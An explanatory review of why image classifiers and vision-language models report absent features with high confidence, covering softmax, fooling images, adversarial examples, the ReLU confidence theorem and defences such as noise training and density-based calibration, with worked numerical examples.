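# Why vision models confidently report features that are absent, and how this relates to adversarial examples

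## What a vision model reports, and what it means for a feature to be absent

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers set by training on many labelled pictures. They do well on photographs that resemble their training pictures, but given television static, a classifier may return "lion" with a probability above 99%, though no person would see a lion there. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have a related fault: they sometimes describe objects or entire pictures that nobody supplied. Researchers also study adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an ordinary photograph changes the classifier's label. They disagree about whether these failures share a cause,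 and the question is hard to state without first settling what a model reports, what "confident" means and what it takes for a feature to be absent.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, is a 28 × 28 grid with one brightness value per cell, or 784 numbers. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has three values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. The network transforms this list layer by layer. In *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described networks of 10 to 30 layers in which the first layer responds to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The network's final output is one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number or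 zero.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

p(class j) = exp(logit j) / [exp(logit 1) + … + exp(logit K)]

A small model with three classes, cat, dog and car, might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0 for an image of static. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for car. The model reports "cat", and its softmax confidence, the largest of these probabilities, is 66.5%.

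This arithmetic cannot produce "none of these", because the three probabilities must sum to one whatever the picture shows. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so −8, −9 and −10 give the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0. If a logit measures evidence, a picture with hardly any evidence for any class can get the same percentages as a picture with plenty of evidence for every class and slightly more for cat. Widening the differences raises the top probability sharply, so logits of 20, 10 and 0 give cat 99.995%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many confident errors to the fast-growing exponential in softmax, since small additions to the logits can change the output substantially, which makes an even spread over the classes uncommon on unfamiliar inputs.

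The underlying premise is that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a model that has only the classes cat and dog. The model has to label a photograph of a cactus as one or the other. If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the model may give each class 50%, which looks like indecision, although separate yes-or-no scores for the same picture might have been 90% each.

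A longer list of labels does not solve this. Some vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, classify an image by comparing it with whatever text labels the user types in. Their training data from the internet covers almost any object one can think of, but the user's list is still finite. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six such classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, deleting the correct label from the list each time so that every answer was wrong. They then checked whether a confidence threshold could separate these answers from the correct ones the same models gave with the full list. A threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers let through roughly as many wrong ones. Adding more labels made the problem worse, because the models then confused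 the labels with one another.

### Regions, boundaries and gradients

We can treat every possible picture as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, which gives 784 axes for an MNIST digit. The decision region of "cat" is the set of points where cat has the top score. A decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the top score. In the three-class model, the regions fill the entire space apart from ties, so even an image of television static lies in the region of cat, dog or car.

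Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training pictures come. *Radial Prediction Layer* counts an input as far from it if the probability of drawing such an input as a training example is approximately zero, as it is for static. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "out-of-distribution" more loosely, for data collected at a different time and possibly under different conditions. That could include an ordinary photo taken on next year's phone.

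A picture can be far from the nearest decision boundary whether or not it is close to the training data. Softmax confidence is related to the boundary, since neither of two tied classes can exceed 50%, and confidence rises as the gap between the winning logit and the others grows. The formula doesn't measure how far the picture is from the training photographs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes the usual view that a softmax layer, taken in isolation, can learn to give middling probabilities where classes overlap, as with a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, but fails to lower its confidence far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) offers a leading hypothesis based on this geometry for fooling images, which are unrecognisable pictures that a classifier labels with near certainty. It proposes that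 the region a classifier assigns to a class may be far larger than the area its training examples occupy, so a synthetic image can be deep inside the region while looking nothing like the class.

Moving through the space in a useful direction requires the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when each pixel value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranked pixels by the size of these rates, since the pixels with the largest rates need the least change to affect the class score the most. A small step along the gradient raises the score, and many steps can turn a blank image into something the model labels with near certainty.

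An image optimised for a high cat probability, rather than a high cat logit, may owe part of its score to being unlike a dog. In the three-class example, raising the cat logit by 0.1 increases the cat probability by about 2.2 percentage points, while lowering the dog logit by 0.1 increases it by about 1.6 points without adding any evidence for a cat.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model's output changes but a person's answer would not. A robust model is one trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count this method, called adversarial training, among the most promising defences, although it reduces accuracy somewhat.

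### Two meanings of "confident"

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class, and this is often high even for ordinary images. *ADS-C* (2026) gives the median top probability of three image classifiers on their evaluation sets. The median was above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It was 0.9996 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 0.994 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. A score of 99% is therefore unremarkable for networks like these, and on CIFAR-10 it would be well below the median. When a paper reports that a meaningless pattern reached 99%, the network may have been no more confident than it is on an ordinary photograph.

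Such probabilities are trustworthy if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time on pictures to which it gives 80%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that accurate modern networks are systematically overconfident, and that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are better calibrated than older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant. Dividing by 2 in the three-class example lowers the probability of cat from 66.5% to 50.6%. The model still labels the static a cat, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest.

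The top probability does carry some information when compared across inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network and got a mean top probability of 77%, which makes no sense as a degree of certainty. But real test photographs mostly got even higher probabilities, so ranking inputs by top probability separated them from the noise with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Nobody had optimised this noise to fool the network, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would work on images optimised to do so.

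A model that answers in text can also be confident in a different sense, by expressing no doubt in its wording. For example, it writes that the X-ray shows a nodule, without saying "perhaps" or mentioning that the file failed to upload. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as a description of visual input that nobody provided, given without expressing uncertainty or marking the description as hypothetical. In the paper's tests, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, gave such descriptions over 60% of the time on average when asked about missing images.

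Vision-language models of this kind also compute softmax probabilities, but over possible next words. The probability that "nodule" follows "the X-ray shows a" is different from the probability that the X-ray shows a nodule. The figures from the two literatures also can't be compared directly, because a 99% softmax score applies to a single picture and label, while the 60% from Asadi and colleagues is a frequency over many questions. A low mirage rate would not be evidence about a classifier's softmax scores.

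### Three standards of absence

Nobody disputes that static contains no lion. Other cases depend on the standard one applies.

By the simplest standard, a feature is absent if it was not in the scene, so a cat is absent from a photograph if no cat was in front of the camera. Users usually care about what was in the scene, such as whether a patient has a tumour. The standard works less well for drawings and computer-generated patterns, which never had a scene. It also counts a cat behind the sofa as present, although no pixel shows it.

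Another standard counts a feature as absent if people who look at the picture do not see it there. Most work on unrecognisable images relies on this standard, but its weakness is that people vary in what they see. Nguyen and colleagues admit that a viewer who already knows the label can pick out traces of the class in some of their images, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* stresses that human annotators are also divided over some ordinary pictures, so a single "correct" label hides their disagreement.

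The last standard is statistical: a feature is absent if nothing in the pixels predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact version. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) over the data distribution is at least some positive number ρ. A measure of how furry the picture is may be useful in this sense, and so may a function that no person could name or notice. Ilyas and colleagues argue that because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, classifiers tend to use any signal that helps, and training does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

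An invented example shows how the standards can conflict. Suppose someone trains a cat detector on photographs, half of which show cats. One faulty camera took 95% of the cat pictures and only 5% of the others. It brightens every second column of pixels by one step out of 255, which is too little for anyone to notice. Let f be +1 where these faint stripes are present and −1 where they are missing. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.9, so the stripes are a very useful feature, and a detector that relied only on them would be right 95% of the time. If someone then used the faulty camera to photograph a garden with no cat in it, this detector would report "cat" with 95% confidence. Nobody looking at the photograph would see a cat or stripes. But the stripes would be present in the pixels, and 19 out of 20 striped training pictures showed cats, so 95% is the calibrated confidence for a striped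 picture from that collection.

The cat evidence is absent by the first two standards but not by the third. The example also shows why adversarial examples are relevant here. Adding the same faint stripes to a picture of a car from another camera makes the detector answer "cat", so the altered picture is an adversarial example. Whether real networks resemble this detector is a contested empirical question.

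The statistical standard is also limited, because it defines usefulness as an average over a data distribution that almost never produces static. We can ask whether a frame of static contains a pattern that is useful on photographs, but the definition doesn't determine whether that pattern is evidence of anything *in static*.

### The word "over-interpretation"

In June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that even a fairly simple network "can be used to over-interpret an image". They were describing a procedure, soon known as DeepDream, that repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen whatever a network has detected in it, until a detailed bird emerges from a cloud. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gave the word, without the hyphen, a technical sense in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of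 an image that hold nothing meaningful to people, even though those pixels are unaltered. Below, "over-interpretation" with a hyphen means the general failure of a model confidently reporting a class or feature that people do not find in the input. The narrower sense always appears with the names of Carter and colleagues.

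## High confidence on noise and unrecognisable images

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images using only a classifier's scores as a guide, hoping the results would look like the classes in question. They used two classifiers that were standard in 2014. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, put a wrong label first for 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, a smaller network for MNIST digits, mislabelled 0.94% of test digits.

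### How the search worked

The main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the ones that score better. This version kept one champion image for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it and ran the classifier on the result. If the altered image scored higher for any class than that class's champion, it replaced that champion. A descendant of the "lizard" champion could therefore become the champion for "bagel".

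The team encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, an image was a list of pixel values that started as random noise. Each value initially had a 10% chance of changing in each generation, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. Pixels changed independently of their neighbours, so these images still looked like television static.

In the indirect encoding, a small formula took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. The same formula coloured every pixel, so one change to it altered the whole picture. Its sine waves and bell curves tended to give the images symmetry and repeated motifs. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name visitors had given it.

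A third method used gradient ascent instead of evolution to increase the probability of a chosen class, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise.

### What the classifiers accepted

Within 50 generations, every evolutionary run with direct encoding had produced images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, median confidence was 99.99% with both encodings. The images looked nothing like handwriting, although the regular patterns labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

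AlexNet was much harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%. The search produced static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence for only 45 classes.

The regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many. That is about as high as AlexNet's median of 86.7% on the ImageNet validation photographs it classified correctly, and higher than its median of 60.3% on the full validation set. Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of its images were unrecognisable too.

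Many of the regular patterns had some feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that an image can score highly in the search if it has features that separate its class from the other 999, even if the rest of the object is missing. When they erased some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score. Real photographs seldom show repeated rows of buttons or many pairs of fox ears, so a network that had learned the overall layout of objects should give such images lower scores. Nguyen and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that these networks learn small and medium-sized features more than global structure.

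Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, both based on ImageNet having far more classes of dogs and cats than of cars. The network may have overfitted dogs and cats less because it saw so many of them. Or softmax may be the cause, because a pattern that raises the score of one spaniel breed also raises the scores of similar breeds, which prevents any single breed from getting a high probability. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

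Some of the patterns also fooled networks that were not used in the search. Two ImageNet networks differing only in their random starting values gave the same top label to 64.4% of the regular patterns, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1% of cases. About one image in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. The search also worked against the averaged scores of three different networks, reaching at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. The patterns' effect depends partly on something that separately trained networks have in common, but also a good deal on what is specific to one network.

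### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious response is to train a network with an extra class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of their regular patterns to ImageNet as class 1,001, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

The same idea failed on MNIST. The team trained 15 networks in sequence, adding fooling images from the earlier networks to each new training set. The median confidence dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but was 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set.

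"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" suggests that regular patterns may be easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. In a check that supports this, the retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. It had learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding, so the fall in median confidence to 11.7% is weak evidence that it would resist fooling images of another style.

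### Random noise and noise that someone searched for

All of these images were produced by a search with access to the classifier's scores, and even then most of the static images failed to get high confidence from AlexNet. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the separate question of how a classifier responds to unoptimised noise.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the same networks' confidence on random noise and on noise adjusted to raise that confidence. They made the random noise from random values or the shuffled pixels of training pictures, then smoothed it and stretched its contrast. For the adjusted noise, they started from noise images and used 200 gradient steps to search for nearby images that gave higher confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a brightness scale from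 0 to 1. The table gives the mean top probabilities for networks with ordinary training.

| Training data | Test pictures of the same kind | Random noise | Searched-for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

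Confidence on random noise is much too high, since an even spread over ten classes would give each class 10%. But it is lower than on real pictures in every row, so the top probability still helps to detect noise. For the CIFAR-10 network, ranking inputs by top probability separated photographs from random noise with a score of 83, against 50 for chance. On noise optimised for high confidence, the score fell to 3.5 because the network gave the noise higher probabilities than nearly all of the photographs. Hein and colleagues saw nothing resembling a digit or an object in the optimised images.

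A change of 0.3 per pixel would be obvious on a photograph, but here the starting picture is already noise, so there is nothing to preserve. The two columns relate to different dangers. A broken sensor might produce something like random noise, but searched-for noise requires an attacker who can compute the network's gradients or at least query its scores many times.

### How unrecognisable the images are

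Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not report testing this on people. Zhou and Firestone ran such tests online for *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), with about 200 people in most experiments. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label.

The first experiment used 48 of the regular patterns. Participants chose between the machine's label and a label from one of the other images, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version, participants saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them still picked the machine's label more often than chance. Another group saw the same 48 labels but was asked "What is this?", with no mention of guessing the machine's answer, and 90% of them beat chance.

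Zhou and Firestone also tested eight evolved images that look like static. Participants saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins and had to pick the matching static. Eighty-one percent of participants did better than chance, and each of the eight images was matched correctly more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone mention that each image, when viewed closely, has a small object-like patch, often near the centre.

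These percentages are the share of people who did better than guessing, not the share of answers that matched. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* With 48 labels, guessing gives an average of one match in 48 trials, so participants with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By this rule, participants guessing at random would show about 45% agreement. The average participant matched the machine on 10% of the images, or about five of the 48, where chance is 2%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the images.

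Agreement also varied greatly between images. Most people would agree that the image labelled "chain-link fence" looks like one. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Other images fell between these extremes, with a colour or a curve that fits the machine's label but also fits several other labels.

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people had been making educated guesses from such features. One image contains a bright orange curve that the network labels "volcano". The researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, instead of random labels, because these could all have an orange curve. Over ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were chosen this way, with chance at 25%. The network had labelled each image with more than 99% confidence, even though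 the rival labels were also available to it.

They also used a gradient method to make new static for AlexNet and a later network, ResNet-18. Participants had to choose which of three such images contained the named object. Their agreement with the networks was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. In the earlier study, agreement on evolved static was 29%, where chance was 12.5%, so evolved static may have faint traces of the class that gradient-made static lacks.

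Many fooling images do not fool even a second network, so people's failure to read them may prove little. The team therefore selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. When the alternative labels were also tempting, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. The team had first removed any pattern that looked like a genuine example of its class, and had chosen the tempting alternatives by hand. Both steps lower agreement between people and networks. The result is good evidence that people do not find the networks' label uniquely fitting, but it doesn't establish that the patterns have no features of the class.

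Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised the objects in the ordinary sense. They distinguish looking like something from looking to *be* that thing. A cloud may look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier has no separate outputs for these two judgments. For many regular patterns, the network's mistake is therefore its certainty, since a person given the right labels to choose from may also see some resemblance. The static images made with gradients are a clearer case of a network reporting a class that people do not see in the picture at all.

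### Large regions and "rubbish" inputs

Nguyen and colleagues trace the high scores to what a classifier learns. AlexNet and LeNet are discriminative models, trained to fit p(y|X), the probability of a label y given a picture X, which requires only boundaries between the classes. Such models do not provide p(X), a measure of how usual the picture itself is. A generative model, in the paper's sense, fits the joint probability p(y, X), from which p(X) can be computed.

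A classifier can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a model separates cats from dogs using only body weight w in kilograms, and training gives it the rule that the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 0.3 × (w − 12). The boundary is at 12 kg. A 25 kg dog gets a "dog" probability of 98%, and a 5,000 kg elephant gets one that rounds to 100%. No training example weighed anywhere near 5,000 kg, but the rule assigns every weight to one of the two classes, and its confidence rises with distance from the boundary.

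Nguyen and colleagues hypothesised that decision regions are oversized, so fooling images can lie far from both the boundary and the training examples. Small adversarial perturbations, by contrast, move a photograph across a nearby boundary. The researchers proposed this hypothesis to explain why their search had succeeded, but they did not measure the regions.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a closely related idea within days of the fooling-image paper. They use the term "rubbish class" for degenerate inputs that a person would not put in any of the training categories. They attribute high confidence on these inputs to networks behaving too much like linear functions, whose outputs become more extreme the further an input is from the data. If they are right, any input far from the data should produce high confidence, so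 finding one should not require a clever search.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested digit classifiers on 10,000 samples of noise, with each pixel value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier made an error if it gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network, which computes piecewise-linear functions, made an error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit lowered the error rate to 68%, so forcing the probabilities to sum to one accounted for only some of the errors.

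These figures are higher than those of Hein and colleagues for random noise on MNIST, and one likely reason is how far the noise is from the all-black image. A normal sample with 784 values is typically about 28 units away. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the all-white image is also 28 units away, and no image on that scale is farther. Half of the normal values are also negative, which is impossible for pixels on that scale.

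A softmax regression, which computes its logits directly as weighted sums of the pixels, made errors on 59.8% of the same noise, so depth was not the cause. A radial basis function (RBF) network made no errors. Its evidence for a class falls off with distance from stored points, so it has no evidence for any class far from the data. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper models with similar units, the ones that resisted adversarial perturbations did badly even on their training data.

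The errors on random noise were spread very unevenly across classes. On MNIST the maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none "8". On CIFAR-10 a similar network labelled about half "frog" and none "airplane". Random noise alone therefore doesn't yield an image for every class, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had produced one for each. But taking one gradient step from a fresh noise sample towards the desired class was often enough. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the long evolutionary search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the attractive, regular geometric patterns came from the encoding.

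### The theorem on ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues turned the observation about distant points into a theorem. It concerns ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of pieces. Within one piece the same units are active throughout, and every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

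logit k = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the image, v_k holds one weight per pixel for class k, and a_k is the constant. The weights and constants change from piece to piece. Each piece is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The theorem is about multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a number α. If no piece gives two classes exactly the same weights, the top softmax probability approaches 100% for almost every x as α grows.

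The proof follows the straight path along which the image moves as α increases. Each piece is convex, so the path cannot leave one and return to it. There are finitely many pieces, so from some value of α onwards the path stays in a single piece. In that piece the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. Apart from exceptional directions with an exact tie, one class has the largest v_k · x. Its lead over every other class grows linearly with α, while the constants a_k stay fixed. Softmax exponentiates these leads, so the total probability of the other classes approaches zero.

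In the three-class model, static gave logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car, and a cat probability of 66.5%. If the network adds no constant (bias) terms, multiplying every pixel value by 5 also multiplies the logits by 5. They become 10, 5 and 0, and the cat probability rises to 99.3%, even though the image is brighter but has no more structure than before.

Constant terms in the logits can delay high confidence as α grows, but they cannot prevent it. Suppose the logits along the path are 2α for cat, α + 3 for dog and 0 for car. Dog leads cat by 4 to 2 at α = 1, and they tie at α = 3. At α = 10 the logits are 20, 13 and 0, and the model reports cat with 99.9% confidence.

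The condition about identical weights is mild. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant. The unlimited scaling is a much more serious restriction because real pixel values have a maximum. If the pixel values in an image of static are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 5 pushes four-fifths of them above 1. The theorem guarantees nothing about images within the permitted range.

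Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters. They scaled random static until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved out-of-range values back into the permitted range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8, about seven values in eight end up at the maximum, so these are valid but heavily saturated images. All four networks can therefore be nearly certain about meaningless images within the permitted range, although the unscaled noise in the table did not get such high scores.

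The theorem's proof also relies on the logits being piecewise linear, as they are in ReLU networks. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, described ReLU networks as covering almost all standard models, but vision transformers have since become common. Transformers multiply and normalise quantities that depend on the input, so their logits are not piecewise linear and the proof does not carry over to them. The noise measurements from 2014 to 2018 also can't be assumed to hold for current models.

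### Calibration and training on noise

Temperature scaling does not remove the effect, because multiplying the input by a larger α cancels the division of the logits by the temperature. With a temperature of 2 in the three-class model, multiplying the static by 10 instead of 5 again gives logits of 10, 5 and 0 after the division. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because confidence on these inputs is high.

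Another remedy is to train the network to be unsure about noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise and penalised any confidence above an even spread across the classes. For the CIFAR-10 network, confidence on random noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Confidence was still 98.5% on noise found by searching for high-confidence inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014. They trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but changing the noise by one gradient step could still fool it.

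Hein and colleagues then adapted adversarial training by searching around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and penalising its confidence there. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 11.2% on noise found by the same kind of search, even though the search ran five times as long in testing as in training. The error rate on ordinary test photographs did not rise.

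The improvement extended to only some unfamiliar pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on photographs of house numbers. It stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the network's training data but show other kinds of object. Training on noise had taught the network little about objects outside its list of classes. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues were still measuring this problem with unlisted objects in vision-language classifiers in 2024.

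It also did not eliminate the effect of scaling, which the theorem shows is unavoidable for any ReLU network that meets its condition. On CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After the pixel values had been moved back into the permitted range, 3.4% of the images still had confidence above 95%, down from 99.9% of them. For the house-number network, half of the images were still above 95% confidence.

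### Asking how usual the picture is

Nguyen and colleagues had proposed a different solution: use a model that also estimates p(X), the probability of the image itself, and discount its confidence when p(X) is low. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet scale to ImageNet.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption that a generative model assigns low probability to images unlike its training data. They trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact probability density for an image, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then gave it photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher probability density. A filter that discarded the least probable images would therefore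 have removed CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few odd pictures had not distorted the average. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more probable than house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model. The density depended more on such statistics than on whether a picture showed the kind of thing the model was trained on.

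Meinke and Hein therefore chose a cruder density model whose behaviour far from the data they could control. They fit one density to the training pictures, p(x|in), and another to a large collection of miscellaneous images, p(x|out). Each is a sum of 100 bell curves. The final probability is a weighted average of the classifier's answer and an even spread over the M classes:

p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + λ · (1/M) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

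The number λ sets how common unfamiliar inputs are relative to familiar ones, and Meinke and Hein set it to 1. If the three-class model gives the brightened static 99.3% for cat, and p(x|out) is 99 times p(x|in), then the classifier's answer gets a weight of 1% and the even spread gets 99%. The reported probability of cat is then 34.0%. The label is still "cat" because the averaging never changes the order of the classes.

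The guarantee requires every bell curve in the second density to be wider than every one in the first. Far from the training data, the second density is then much larger than the first, and Meinke and Hein prove that all class probabilities approach 1/M, even if the classifier inside is a ReLU network. They also derive an upper limit on the confidence throughout a neighbourhood of a given image, which no attack within that neighbourhood can exceed. Around samples of uniform noise, they certified neighbourhoods in which their model's confidence stays below 1.1/M, or 11% with ten classes. When they searched the same neighbourhoods for images that receive high confidence, each of the other detection methods they compared failed on at least one data set.

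This protection depends on how good the two densities are. Where p(x|in) is much larger than p(x|out), the formula returns the classifier's own confidence almost unchanged. The proof is therefore strongest for static and other inputs far from the training pictures, and it gives no assurance about an unfamiliar object in a photograph if the bell curves place that photograph among the training pictures.

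## Confident classification from a few meaningless pixels

Nguyen and colleagues synthesised their fooling images, whereas Carter and colleagues took ordinary photographs and covered most of each one, leaving the remaining pixels unchanged. A few dozen scattered pixels were often enough for a classifier to return its original label with at least 99% confidence, even though people could make little of them. Carter's team concluded that the benchmarks contain patterns that predict the label and mean nothing to people, but high confidence scores alone do not establish this.

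### Finding a small set of pixels that is enough

The method comes from an earlier paper on explaining the decisions of any model. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, defined a sufficient input subset as follows. Let x be an image, f(x) the network's probability for a class, and τ a threshold such as 0.99. For a set S of pixels, let x_S be the image in which the pixels in S keep their values and every other pixel has a fixed filler value. Then S is a sufficient input subset if

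f(x_S) ≥ τ, and f(x_S′) < τ for every smaller set S′ inside S.

The definition applies only if the whole image also reaches the threshold. Replacing pixels with filler is called masking. The filler is usually each pixel's average value over the data set, on the reasoning that an average picture should not lead to any noteworthy decision.

Even a 32 × 32 image has 2^1024 subsets of pixels, which is too many to test. The researchers therefore used backward selection, which repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the model's confidence least.

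For example, suppose a network classifies an image of five pixels, A to E, as either ship or truck. With every pixel masked, the ship logit is 2 below the truck logit. Each visible pixel changes the ship logit's lead by a fixed amount: +3 for A, +2 for B, +1 for C, +0.5 for D and −1.5 for E. With all five pixels visible, ship leads by 3, which softmax converts to 95.3% confidence. The confidence threshold in this example is 90%.

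In the first round, the program masks each pixel in turn and then restores it. The ship probability is 50.0% without A, 73.1% without B, 88.1% without C, 92.4% without D and 98.9% without E. Masking E leaves the highest probability, so E stays masked. The program repeats this with the remaining pixels until none are left.

| Round | Pixel masked | Pixels still visible | Probability of ship |
|---|---|---|---|
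| Start | none | A, B, C, D, E | 95.3% |
| 1 | E | A, B, C, D | 98.9% |
| 2 | D | A, B, C | 98.2% |
| 3 | C | A, B | 95.3% |
| 4 | B | A | 73.1% |
| 5 | A | none | 11.9% |

The program then starts from the fully masked image and restores pixels in reverse order. Restoring A gives 73.1%, which is too low, and adding B gives 95.3%. The sufficient input subset is {A, B}, and neither pixel reaches 90% alone.

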